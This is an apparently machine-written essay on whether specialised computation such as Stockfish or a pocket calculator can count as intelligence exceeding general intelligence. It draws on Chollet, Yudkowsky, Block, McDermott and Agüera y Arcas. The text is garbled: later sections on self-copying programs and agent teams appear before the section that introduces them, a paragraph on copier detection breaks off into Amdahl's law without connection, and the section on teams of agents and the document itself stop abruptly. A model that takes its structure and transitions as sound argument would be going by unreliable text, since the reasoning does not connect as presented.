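# Can Specialised Computation Count as an Intelligence That Exceeds General Intelligence?

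## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

The claim is that specialised computation is a form of intelligence and can rank above general intelligence, especially when people run many copies of it and divide a problem among parts that each specialise in one piece. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) usually rank general intelligence higher. Specialised computation is computation built for one kind of problem, such as doing arithmetic in a pocket calculator or choosing moves in a chess program. General intelligence is the ability to succeed, or learn to succeed, at a wide range of problems, including unfamiliar ones.

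A chess engine and an ordinary adult make a good test case. Stockfish is a free program that chooses chess moves and does nothing else. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a lead of $d$ points predicts an average score per game of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts one point and a draw half. The human record is 2882. A forum post, *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, puts the engine at about 3700. For a lead of 800 the formula gives 0.99, or ninety-nine points from a hundred games against the best human player at his peak. The figure is rough. The Computer Chess Index (2026) rated Stockfish 18 between 3553 and 3665, depending on how much time the engines had per game, but engines earn those ratings by playing one another, so they don't line up exactly with human ones. The Stockfish developers have since released version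 19, which is up to 44 points stronger.

Even with these corrections, an ordinary adult would lose every game to Stockfish. But the adult can cook dinner, argue with a landlord and learn a new card game in an evening, and Stockfish can't do any of that. Which of the two is more intelligent?

To answer "Stockfish", and mean it in the full sense, one has to hold three things:

1. Specialised computation is intelligence.
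2. Specialised computation can exceed general intelligence.
3. Some common scale exists on which to rank the two.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. Someone might grant that a calculator has a little intelligence and still place it far below a small child. Someone else might say that Stockfish exceeds every person at chess but isn't intelligent, just as a crane can lift more than any weightlifter but isn't an athlete. A person who thinks no common scale exists can still call chess engines intelligent, but can't say that they are more or less intelligent than people.

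### Tasks, specialists and generalists

In this report, a task is a kind of problem on which someone can judge success, such as playing chess or forecasting a storm's path. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) defines a task more precisely, using four parts: a current state, a rule that produces situations from that state, a rule that scores each response, and a rule that updates the state afterwards. In chess, a situation is a board position and a response is a move.

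Whether a system is "better at its task" depends on how broadly someone defines the task, because tasks have no natural size. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a position in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them, because Black can shuffle the king about behind a blockade for ever. People who have just learnt the rules can see that the game is a draw. Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White until it searches far enough ahead to reach the rule that ends a game after fifty moves without progress. A beginner can therefore beat the engine at judging blockaded positions, even though the engine beats everybody at winning chess games.

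A specialised capability is high performance on one task or a narrow family of tasks, and little or no ability at others. A system with such a capability is a specialist, and a system with general intelligence is a generalist. Specialisation and generality are matters of degree. A program that plays chess, Go and shogi is a little less specialised than Stockfish, which plays only chess, and no person can do everything.

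Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can handle, as distinct from how well it does any one of them. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from a Google DeepMind group, classifies systems by both, in a table with rows for performance and columns for generality. Stockfish is in the narrow column at the highest level, "superhuman", which means better than all humans. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is one level lower. Calculator software is at the bottom, under "No AI", although it calculates better than anyone alive and so belongs beside Stockfish by the table's own measure of performance. Its place reflects a judgement about what counts as AI, which no arithmetic score could change. Whether specialised computation is intelligence at all is likewise a dispute about classification that performance scores cannot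 settle.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) offers one current answer to how wide a "wide range" of tasks is. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition, and proposes to compare a system with a broad sample of adults on each. This gives the system ten scores rather than one. Stockfish would presumably get the lowest possible score on nearly all ten faculties.

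### Doing a task and learning to do it

Many disputes about machine intelligence are about whether "intelligence" means the ability to do things or the ability to learn to do them. In people, the two go together. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learnt it, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn many other things. Chess skill in a person is therefore decent evidence of general ability. Chollet points out that this inference fails for a machine that acquired its skill some other way.

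His formal scheme separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it produces, which responds to situations. During training, the skill program responds, the task returns a score and feedback, and the intelligent system updates itself and produces a new skill program. This repeats until training ends. Evaluation tests the last skill program, now frozen, without the intelligent system. A training algorithm for neural networks is an intelligent system in this sense, and the finished network that plays one game is a skill program.

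Stockfish, as people download it, is a skill program. It does not get better at chess by playing more games. Any learning that went into it happened earlier, in its developers' minds and on their computers.

Definitions of AI have fallen on both sides of this line for decades. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, described AI in 1968 as the science of making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them, a definition Stockfish easily meets. Stockfish clearly fails a definition that Chollet traces to John McCarthy, another founder, which concerns tasks that the machine has never seen and that nobody prepared it for. Chollet's own definition is closer to McCarthy's. It equates intelligence with skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how little experience and built-in knowledge a system needs to become good at a new task. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow put it more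 briefly as "the capacity to acquire capacity", a definition that *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) revives.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition of general intelligence based on performance can be so loose that existing systems meet it trivially. A definition based on learning can be so closely tied to one kind of abstract puzzle that a test built on it measures skill at those puzzles.

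Definitions based on learning face another worry, about systems that have finished learning. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) writes the efficiency of learning as

$$I_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\Delta C_u}{W_{\text{diss}}}$$

where $\Delta C_u$ is the useful structure a system gains over some period and $W_{\text{diss}}$ is the physical work it dissipates in gaining it. A system that has stopped learning gains nothing, so the fraction is zero. But a zero here means only that the system isn't acquiring anything at present. The structure it has already built up, $C_u$ itself, is still there and still at work, and the paper counts that as intelligence too.

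That seems right, within limits. A grandmaster who learns nothing new this afternoon is still intelligent. But the grandmaster could learn something tomorrow, unlike a downloaded copy of Stockfish. So the formula shows that a system can be intelligent while it isn't learning, but leaves open whether a system that can never learn is intelligent at all.

### The usual ranking

Most discussions of AI rank systems in three levels: narrow AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI) at about the human level, and superintelligence. Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in 1997 in a paper that took the human brain as the standard, and Shane Legg coined it again independently in 2001, as Burnell and colleagues recount.

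The best-known statements of the ranking come from the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the ranking and quote both men at length in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that narrow AI performs a specific, useful function that once required human intelligence, and does so "at human levels or better". He expected such systems to broaden and combine until they became as flexible as people. He had been saying something similar since at least 1991, when he told an interviewer that such programs "become idiots again" outside their area of expertise (reprinted in TechRadar's *What will people do in the year 2050*).

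In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest. He grants that bats read sonar better than people do, that calculators beat us at arithmetic and that chess programs beat us at chess, but he places the best AI of that time far below the human baseline in general intellectual ability. He imagines a machine rising from there to match one human, then all of humanity combined, and then going far beyond that. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) explains that the definition needs this breadth because computers have long outperformed us in narrow domains "from arithmetic to chess", and would otherwise already count as superintelligent.

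A chess engine therefore ranks below a person despite playing better chess, because the steps go by breadth first and depth matters only once the breadth is there. Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall. The levels that Morris and colleagues define work in the same way. A general system earns a level by its minimum performance over most tasks, so one spectacular result does not raise its level. A system can also be superintelligent without beating people at every task. Arbital's *Superintelligent* gives the example of noughts and crosses, where a superintelligence could do no better than a careful person because perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw.

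Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any single scale of intelligence is arbitrary. Other critics of the ranking doubt that people are general enough to be its middle step.

### What "exceeds" can mean

A good deal of the argument over specialists and generalists goes wrong on the word "exceeds", which has at least three meanings.

"Exceeding general intelligence" can mean being better than a generalist at the specialist's own task. Stockfish undisputedly exceeds every person in this sense, and chess games can show this without a common scale of intelligence. It is less clear whether a specialist would also beat a very capable generalist machine, which might be as fast and have the same chess books to study.

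It can also mean standing higher on an overall scale, which requires deciding how much weight each task gets in the combined score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are a hundred tasks, each scored from 0 to 100. The engine scores 100 at chess and 0 at everything else, while the adult scores 5 at chess and 50 at everything else. With equal weights, the engine averages 1 and the adult about 49.6. For the engine to come out ahead, chess would need more than about 34 per cent of the total weight. Hardly anyone would weight chess that heavily, except perhaps someone who wanted a system only for chess.

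"Exceeds" can also mean having more power, being more useful or lasting longer. These are effects in the world, and they can be entirely separate from skill. The standard example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learnt chess in 2017 without studying human games. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) offers a bet that AlphaZero would win a hundred games against all the world's grandmasters, working together with a day for each move, before they won one. Yet its strength at chess gave it no wider power over anybody. A mediocre skill may also change more than a brilliant one if it is available in the right place at the right price.

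It is easy to slip from one meaning to another. The forum post *Is superintelligence here already* moves from AlphaZero's superhuman play in three board games to the conclusion that AI has already far surpassed human intelligence. That conclusion is about an overall scale, so it doesn't follow from performance on the specialist's own tasks without some weighting of different tasks. The post is also informal, which makes it weak evidence.

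It is still about as close as anyone comes to asserting the whole claim. No single author defends all of it, including the copying and the division of labour, and its parts come from writers who would not all agree with one another. Task-based definitions like Minsky's support the idea that specialised computation is intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against a common scale. Their argument removes the ranking that puts specialists at the bottom, but it would also stop anyone from putting them at the top.

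*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, 2026) argues that a system devoted to one task will tend to beat one that spreads limited resources over many. The paper also sorts definitions of AGI by whether they concern learning or doing. It favours learning, and proposes maximising the speed at which a system picks up new skills. By that measure the chess engine Stockfish scores zero, because it cannot learn a second game.

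## Is a system that does one kind of computation well intelligent?

A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display always picks the one correct answer out of a hundred million possible ones. People who consider this at least slightly intelligent usually base their judgment on what the calculator computes or achieves. Others say it isn't intelligent because it can't do anything else or learn to, or because of how it arrives at its answers.

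### Computation in fluids and weather

The most generous argument for "yes" comes from the physicist Stephen Wolfram in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). In the section *Intelligence in the Universe*, he starts from the common assumption that intelligence has something to do with sophisticated computation, and he finds that such computation needs very little machinery. Many of his examples are cellular automata, which in their simplest form are rows of black and white cells. At each step, a cell's new colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours, so the whole rule fits in a table with eight entries. One of these rules, rule 110, can carry out any computation that a laptop can, given the right starting row and enough time and space.

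Wolfram generalises from such cases to a Principle of Computational Equivalence, under which a vast range of systems, many of them with very simple rules, perform equally sophisticated computations. Moving air is one of these systems. So if sophisticated computation makes a system intelligent, the weather is intelligent, and so are many other systems.

Wolfram considers whether intelligence requires something more, such as learning, adaptation or abstraction, and finds each of these in systems that nobody calls intelligent. Water that carves a channel in rock leaves a lasting structure that affects its later course, which is a kind of memory. A fluid that flows round an awkward obstacle ends up wasting as little energy as possible, which is a kind of adaptation. The intermediate steps of almost any computation can be seen as abstract representations of its input. He guesses that no general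 definition of intelligence exists, and that any workable definition will depend on particular details of human beings.

This argument depends on its opening assumption, which is easy to reject. Even if we accept it, the result for specialised computation is odd. Multiplication is simple compared with turbulence, so a thunderstorm has a better claim to intelligence than a calculator. And if a storm, a chess engine and a brain are equally sophisticated, none of them exceeds the others in that respect. Wolfram's principle therefore supports counting specialised computation as intelligence but undermines ranking it above anything else.

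In *Intelligence as Computation*, the roboticist Oliver Brock (2024) argues that all intelligence is computation but that only some computation is intelligent. He proposes that intelligent computations rely on particular principles, which researchers have yet to establish. His view allows us to deny that the weather is intelligent, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a calculator is until someone finds those principles.

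### Counting the outcomes

Nobody can say whether a storm has done well, because a storm isn't trying to do anything. Another way to argue for "yes" therefore begins with a goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposes a measure of how small a target a system hits. Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, starts with all the outcomes that could have happened and ranks them by the system's preferences. He then counts those at least as good as the one the system achieved:

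$$B = -\log_2\left(\frac{\text{outcomes at least as good as the one achieved}}{\text{all possible outcomes}}\right)$$

The result, $B$, is the system's optimization power in bits. Suppose there are 1,024 possible outcomes and a system reliably brings about the best one. The share is 1/1,024, and since 1,024 is $2^{10}$, the system's optimization power is 10 bits. If it only reaches one of the best 32, the share is 1/32 and its optimization power is 5 bits. The calculation is the same whether the outcomes are chess games, seating plans or drug molecules. Each additional bit halves the size of the target. In an earlier post, *Optimization*, Yudkowsky gives 20 bits as enough to hit a one-in-a-million target.

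The word "reliably" matters because a system can score well by chance. A clock that shows the right minute, out of the 720 on its dial, scores about 9.5 bits, and a stopped clock gets the same score twice a day.

Someone could cheat by flipping a coin thirty times, writing down the string of heads and tails, and declaring that the coin "wanted" exactly that string. The coin would then count as having exerted 30 bits. Yudkowsky blocks this by requiring that knowing what a system wants, and how good it is at getting it, shortens the description of what happens next. The preferences assigned to the coin don't help predict the thirty-first flip. He adds that talk of goals should do better than a plain mechanical description. It doesn't for a coin that always lands heads, because "it always lands heads" is already enough to describe what the coin does.

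A thermostat is harder to dismiss because it has what Yudkowsky takes to be the mark of an optimizer, which is that we can predict a narrow result without being able to predict the steps. If someone opens a window or lights the stove, we can't predict exactly how the air will move, but we can predict that the room will end up near the set temperature. If the weather could leave the room anywhere in a 32-degree range and the thermostat keeps it within a one-degree range, that is 5 bits of optimization. A defender of the measure can reply that 5 bits isn't many, and that putting a thermostat near the bottom of the scale is no more absurd than putting a feather near the bottom of a scale of weight.

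These scores can be compared across tasks only after somebody has settled what counts as an outcome and how likely each one was to begin with. The calculator's one answer in a hundred million comes to about 26.6 bits. A chess engine that wins a game has achieved the best of three results, which is only 1.6 bits if win, draw and loss count equally. Nobody would conclude from this that the calculator is more intelligent. If we instead measure how often random legal moves would have beaten the same opponent, which is practically never, the engine's score becomes enormous. The score therefore depends heavily on the comparison chosen. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of such proposals, makes that choice explicit by starting from a default distribution, which describes what one would expect if the system did nothing or took some standard action.

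The measure also ignores how the system reached its result. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared a system that walks to the top of the only hill in a landscape with one that finds the highest peak among many. The two can earn the same score, although finding the highest of many peaks looks much harder. A commenter on *Optimization* objected that if time and resources don't count, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search.

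Yudkowsky addresses this problem in the same post by dividing optimization power by the resources a system uses, and he calls intelligence "efficient optimization". David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell similarly describe intelligence as doing "more with less". By this standard, evolution has little intelligence, since it needed millions of species and immense amounts of time to do what engineers do in years. But measuring efficiency doesn't exclude the calculator, which runs on a solar cell the size of a thumbnail. A system's score also depends on which resource is counted, since it can use little electricity but a lot of data.

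Yudkowsky doesn't use optimization power to argue that narrow systems are intelligent, though others often do. His full definition of intelligence in *Measuring Optimization Power* is "efficient cross-domain optimization", and in the comments he says that he doesn't equate intelligence with a number of bits in some arbitrary domain. Adding "efficient" and "cross-domain" excludes both the calculator and the chess engine. His measure therefore gives a clear sense in which a specialist achieves something improbable, but under his definition that isn't enough to make it intelligent.

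### Amoebas, flatworms and blind search

Biologists have reason to want a measure that doesn't begin with human beings. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, define intelligence as efficiency of search. They take a goal, work out what it would cost to reach it by wandering at random under the same physical constraints, and compare that with what the organism actually spends:

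$$K = \log_{10}\left(\frac{\tau_{\text{blind}}}{\tau_{\text{agent}}}\right)$$

Here $\tau_{\text{blind}}$ is the expected amount of resources used by the random search, and $\tau_{\text{agent}}$ is the expected amount used by the organism's search. A system that does no better than chance has a $K$ of 0, and each one-point increase in $K$ means the ratio of $\tau_{\text{blind}}$ to $\tau_{\text{agent}}$ is ten times larger.

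Chis-Ciure and Levin's simplest case is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that follows traces of a chemical towards food. It takes around 100 seconds to travel a tenth of a millimetre, about ten times its own length. They estimate that random movement would take between 15,000 and 20,000 seconds, or roughly five hours, based on the measured speed at which such cells drift when they have nothing to follow. The amoeba is therefore 150 to 200 times more efficient than chance, with a $K$ of about 2.2. Another common formula for random walks halves the estimated time for random movement and lowers $K$ to just under 2, so the result is fairly robust.

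Their other case is much more dramatic but also much less solid. Barium chloride destroys the heads of most planarian flatworms within three days, but by day 37 the worms have grown new heads that tolerate it. About 2,700 of their gene transcripts change in the process. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires the right change in ten of these, which gives about $5.6 \times 10^{27}$ possible combinations. They assume that 100,000 stem cells each try one combination every thirty hours. Trying them all would take about $10^{20}$ years, which makes the worm $10^{21}$ times more efficient than chance.

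That calculation assumes that only one combination works. If one in a million did, the same 100,000 cells would be expected to find one after about ten rounds of thirty hours, or less than two weeks, and blind search would be faster than the worm. Chis-Ciure and Levin describe their assumptions as conservative, but they also warn that $K$ is only as good as the random-search baseline it uses. That warning fully applies here, because nobody knows the true share of combinations that work.

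Their definition includes an idea from the psychologist William James that the bare ratio omits, namely that intelligence is reaching a fixed goal by varying means. A chess engine does this within its game, since it pursues a win whatever the opponent plays. A calculator has only one procedure for multiplication and no alternative if a circuit fails, and a thermostat has only one switch. James's criterion therefore distinguishes the chess engine from the other two specialists, while a simple count of bits groups all three together.

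Sceptics reply that this uses the word too broadly. The philosopher Fred Adams, one of the critics whom Chis-Ciure and Levin answer, reserves the term "cognition" for systems with representations of the world that can be false. Chis-Ciure and Levin respond with another flatworm experiment. Researchers altered the pattern of electrical voltages in the bodies of one-headed worms. The worms looked normal, but when the researchers cut them, the pieces grew into worms with two heads. The voltage pattern had stored a plan for a future body that differed from the present one. This is a decent answer to Adams, but it sets an unusually demanding standard for machines, because it shifts attention from how well a system performs to what happens inside it.

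### People as users of intelligent tools

A more radical position holds that tools are intelligent and the people who use them are not. On this view, a generalist is anything that repeats what worked before and, when that fails, tries random actions until something new happens, which it remembers. A dog shut out of a room scrabbles at the door, catches the handle by luck, and next time goes straight for the handle. People learn in much the same way, but language lets them keep what others discover by luck. Hardly anyone would have invented the cup, yet a toddler who has seen one finds it obvious. The intelligence lies in the accumulated tools, including arithmetic and by extension the calculator, and humans are very effective generalists who pick them up and use them.

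This view is partly right. Without place-value notation, which few people could have invented, most educated adults couldn't multiply 347 by 86. Much of what looks like personal intelligence is inherited technique. But somebody had to find each technique, and "luck plus memory" doesn't adequately describe how mathematicians or engineers work. Anyone who holds this view must also either accept that a cup is intelligent or explain why a calculator is and a cup isn't. The view is more favourable to specialised computation than any other, but only because it applies "intelligence" to nearly any clever thing people have made.

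### Clocks and breadth

The case for "no" is older than computers. In part V of the *Discourse on Method* (1637), René Descartes considers animals that do some things better than people. He argues that if this skill showed they had minds, they would have better minds than ours and would surpass us in everything. They don't, so he concludes that the skill comes from the way nature has arranged their organs, just as a clock made only of wheels and springs measures time more accurately than a person can with all his wisdom. He describes reason, by contrast, as a "universal instrument" that serves in every kind of situation.

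Descartes's argument is circular if it is meant as a proof, because only someone who already thinks of mind as general would expect an animal that is better at one thing to be better at everything. A defender of narrow intelligence can say that the clock has a tiny amount of intelligence, all of it about time. The argument is better as advice about evidence. When a system excels at one task but fails at closely related ones, a mechanism built for that task explains its performance, and we need not suppose anything more.

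In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, written after IBM's machine beat Kasparov, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) also found it hard to credit the machine with much intelligence, since breadth seems to be the essence of intelligence. Deep Blue could win a game of chess but couldn't recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game afterwards.

McDermott also rejects another argument that appeared in newspapers at the time, that Deep Blue wasn't intelligent because it only searched "blindly" through some 200 million move sequences a second. He points out that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it into small steps that aren't intelligent, and that the firing of a single neuron is as blind as anything in a computer. Grandmasters aren't aware of doing such a search, but they aren't aware of most of what their brains do. Perhaps they compare the board with 10,000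 positions they have studied, and the right one just occurs to them. If a program did the same, its laborious checking would be visible, and people would call it mechanical. He notes that IBM refused to give Kasparov the machine's logs during the match, because a chess master could have read them like an opponent's private analysis.

His conclusion is that Deep Blue is "a 'little bit' intelligent". It has a great deal of knowledge about an incredibly narrow area.

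### Answers from storage

McDermott assumes that if two processes yield essentially the same results and one is intelligent, so is the other. The philosopher Ned Block denies this in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He defends what he calls psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. Two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation, and still one might be fully intelligent and the other not at all.

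Block criticises the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Because judges are gullible, he first strengthens the test so that he isn't attacking a weak version of it. Joseph Weizenbaum's program of the 1960s imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father", and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore removes the judge and offers the opposing side the best definition he can find, which is that conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

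Block's counterexample is a machine that stores every sensible conversation short enough to fit into the test, all written out in advance by people. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the judge's next remark, it looks for a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. Every reply is sensible, but the machine only looks things up. Block concludes that it has no intelligence, and that any intelligence the replies display belongs to the people who wrote them.

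Nobody could build such a machine. There are about $10^{1431}$ ways to arrange a thousand letters and spaces, and even if only one in $10^{1000}$ made sense, the list would still have far more entries than the observable universe has atoms. Block's argument only requires that the machine be possible in principle, because his opponents offer a definition, and a definition has to hold in imaginary cases too. But the impossibility matters for real machines. A system that converses well about everything and fits inside a building can't be doing it by lookup, so its conversation is still evidence of some other kind of processing.

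*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that his machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, so there is no need to look inside it. One possible failure is that a list completed last year would contain no reliable answer to a question about this morning's news.

Researchers have built lookup tables that give the result, under perfect play, of every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, hundreds of trillions in all. When a game reaches one of these positions, Stockfish can consult the tables and play perfectly by retrieval. Earlier in the game, it has to search, and it makes mistakes. Anyone inclined to call Stockfish intelligent would surely be referring to its fallible search rather than its flawless retrieval. This supports Block's view that skill and intelligence are separable, even within one program.

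Specialised systems don't necessarily fail Block's test. Block says that an unfamiliar mechanism doesn't disqualify a system, and he imagines Martians who are plainly intelligent even though their minds work quite differently from human ones. A calculator isn't a lookup table either, since it works out each product by a procedure that covers cases nobody listed. Block also uses "intelligent" to mean something like having thought or reason, not in the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. A chess engine that passed his test would therefore count as a thinking thing, but passing wouldn't show how intelligent it was compared with other thinking things.

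### Skill that somebody else paid for

Chollet objects to equating skill with intelligence because, he argues, developers can produce skill at any fixed task through built-in knowledge or practice. They can build in knowledge by working out the answers themselves and writing them into the program. Block's table is the extreme case of this. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, acquired its skill through practice. It beat the world champions in 2019 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, but ordinary players found ways to beat it within days of getting access.

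His own definition, skill-acquisition efficiency, therefore counts the price. Leaving out the weights and averages of his full formula, the contribution of each task to a system's intelligence looks like this:

$$\text{intelligence} \propto \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{built-in knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalising is hard when the test differs a lot from the training. A lookup table scores zero because it holds all its answers from the start and never has to generalise. A calculator also scores zero. A commenter on the forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* similarly treated specialised abilities as products of intelligence. The commenter suggested that the nearest thing to general intelligence in the mind might be a "skill acquisition module", which would not be generally intelligent itself but would produce specialised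 modules for particular domains.

Yudkowsky comes close to this as well. *Measuring Optimization Power* observes that Deep Blue's programmers did their work once, whereas the machine had to search afresh in every game. People who are hard to impress credit the programmers rather than the machine, and count that credit only once.

The worry about systems that have finished learning also applies to people. Henry Molaison lost nearly all ability to form lasting new memories after a brain operation in 1953, but two years later he scored 112 on an intelligence test, above the average of 100. If we defined intelligence only by lasting gains in skill, we would come close to calling him unintelligent.

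Chollet's defenders can answer that Molaison still solved unfamiliar problems on the spot, and that this is also learning, on a scale of minutes. Similarly, a language model can handle new tasks, such as following the rules of a game a user has just made up, even though its internal settings stay fixed after training.

This defence partly applies to Stockfish, because after about fifteen moves it usually faces a position that has never occurred before. But the novelty is always a new arrangement of pieces under the same rules, which Stockfish can handle. If the rules changed so that knights moved three squares, it couldn't use an explanation of the change. Its developers could, and they would soon produce a version that played the new game well. By Chollet's measure, the intelligence belongs to the whole project, including the people and the training.

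### A calculator, a chess engine and an expert

The criteria disagree mostly about the chess engine. The "trained expert" here is a human chess master who has stopped studying.

| What makes a system intelligent | Pocket calculator | Chess engine | Trained expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated computation | Doubtful, since arithmetic is simple | Probably, along with the weather | Yes, along with the weather |
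| Optimization power on one task | Yes, about 26.6 bits per eight-digit answer | Yes, and more than the expert at chess | Yes |
| Beating blind search by varied means | Beats blind search, but by one fixed means | Yes, within chess | Yes |
| Efficient optimization across domains | No | No | Yes |
| The right kind of inner process | Not ruled out | Not ruled out when it searches; ruled out when it reads from a table | Yes |
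| Skill-acquisition efficiency | No | No, though the project behind it has some | Yes, if the expert could still learn something else |

Breadth and the ability to learn new tasks are the criteria that exclude the chess engine outright, and together they are nearly what "general intelligence" means. Defining "intelligence" by them therefore makes "specialised intelligence" a contradiction and settles the question without examining any machine. Legg and Hutter's well-known measure, which combines performance across many environments, also has breadth built in. However, if achievement on one task is enough, the clock and the thermostat count as intelligent, and if computation is enough, the storm does too.

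McDermott's "little bit" avoids both problems by treating intelligence as a matter of degree. A chess engine can have some and a thermostat almost none, and nobody has to defend a sharp border. But this also makes the next step in the case for specialised systems harder. Stockfish is far stronger at chess than Deep Blue was but no broader, so if the scale mostly measures breadth, chess engines have barely moved up it despite a quarter of a century of progress. On such a scale, a specialised system could move much higher only by adding more tasks or joining with other specialised systems.

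*Computational Life* (2024), by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, describes a "soup" of 131,072 strings, each 64 random bytes long. Only a few of the 256 possible byte values are instructions in a tiny programming language. The computer repeatedly picks two strings at random, joins them, runs the result as a program that can overwrite itself, then cuts it in half and returns both halves to the soup. No string gets a reward for anything. For a long time hardly anything happens, but after a few million interactions some string copies itself over its partner, and its descendants can fill the soup. This happened within 16,000 rounds in 40 per cent of runs. It never happened in SUBLEQ, another language the team tried, although SUBLEQ can also express any computation. So a world in which computation is possible doesn't always produce copiers, at least not in the time anyone has waited.

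Things that copy themselves can then merge into larger wholes. On the early Earth, chemical cycles that reproduced themselves combined with fatty membranes to form the first cells. Later, two kinds of simple cell combined into complex cells, and complex cells combined into animals and plants. Each time, things that had existed independently came to depend on one another, and Agüera y Arcas and Manyika argue that each combination could compute more than its parts. After several such steps, human brains evolved, each with about 86 billion neurons.

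Within the brain, they point to the cortex, the folded outer layer. It consists of small circuits called columns, repeated across a sheet the size of a large dinner napkin. Evolution could enlarge this sheet quickly by adding more columns. Different areas then specialise in sight, hearing, touch or numbers. One area specialises in reading, and it must have learnt to do so, because writing is too recent for evolution to have produced a reading area.

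Societies also divide up computation among people. Nearly 1,000 experts from more than 100 fields wrote questions for a test called Humanity's Last Exam, on subjects ranging from Roman tombstones to hummingbird tendons. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika suspect that a typical person would score close to zero, although humanity as a whole knows the answers. They conclude that humanity is already superintelligent, thanks to its division of labour.

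The cortex is the most persuasive example in this argument, but it's poor evidence for specialised computation. The argument's own proponents say that every area of the cortex starts with the same general way of learning and specialises afterwards. Likewise, each expert in a society was once a child who could have learnt something else. Copying a general learner many times and letting the copies specialise may well produce more intelligence, but it doesn't follow that copying a calculator would, because a calculator can't learn a new job.

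### Copiers that solve nothing

Later experiments complicate the earlier account of the soup. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), again including Agüera y Arcas, built a detector that spots a copier when it first appears, before it spreads. The soup produced its first copier after an average of 2.5 million interactions, or 5 million programs tested, since each interaction changes two programs.

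According to a law named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, if a share $s$ of the work is sequential, $n$ copies speed up the whole job by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s+\frac{1-s}{n}}$$

If a tenth of the work is sequential, ten copies make the job about 5.3 times faster and a hundred make it about 9.2 times faster. No number of copies can make it more than ten times faster.

Calculating a million payslips involves almost no sequential work, so a million calculators could finish in about the time one needs for a single payslip. A chess game is sequential, because a player can't settle on the tenth move until the opponent has answered the ninth. Speed by itself doesn't give a system new abilities, so a million calculators still only do arithmetic and can't be used to judge whether an employee deserves a raise.

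### Teams of agents

A division of labour could do more than save time, since each part can concentrate on one kind of work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from Google and MIT, compared single AI agents with teams of them, testing 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. An agent here is a language model that takes actions, such as searching the web, and uses the results to decide what to do next. In some teams, the agents worked separately and their results were simply combined at the end.

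## Do copying and dividing up computation produce intelligence?

Billions of brain cells, none of them intelligent on its own, make up an intelligent brain. This gives some reason to think that enough simple computations, copied and arranged in the right way, could add up to intelligence. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, two senior figures at Google, give the fullest version of this argument in *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence*. They trace a progression from the simplest things that copy themselves, through cells and brains, to whole societies.

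### From self-copying machines to societies

Around 1950 the mathematician John von Neumann asked what a machine would need in order to build another machine as complex as itself. His design has a tape of instructions, a machine that builds whatever the tape describes, and a machine that copies the tape. If the tape describes both machines, the builder makes a new pair and the copier gives them their own tape, so the new pair can repeat the process. Living cells work in much the same way: ribosomes build proteins from instructions, and an enzyme called DNA polymerase copies the DNA. Von Neumann worked this out a few years before anyone knew the structure of DNA. Nobody simulated his machine until 1994. Agüera y Arcas reports in *Is Life a Form of Computation?* that it had 6,329 cells and a tape of 145,315 more, and that it took 63 billion steps to copy itself once.

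The builder has to read instructions and carry them out, as a general-purpose computer does. Von Neumann showed that a general-purpose machine can copy itself, but much simpler things can too, including programs in Agüera y Arcas's own experiments that do nothing but copy themselves. Agüera y Arcas therefore goes too far in *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?*, an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2025), when he calls the builder argument essentially a mathematical proof that anything that copies itself must be a computer.

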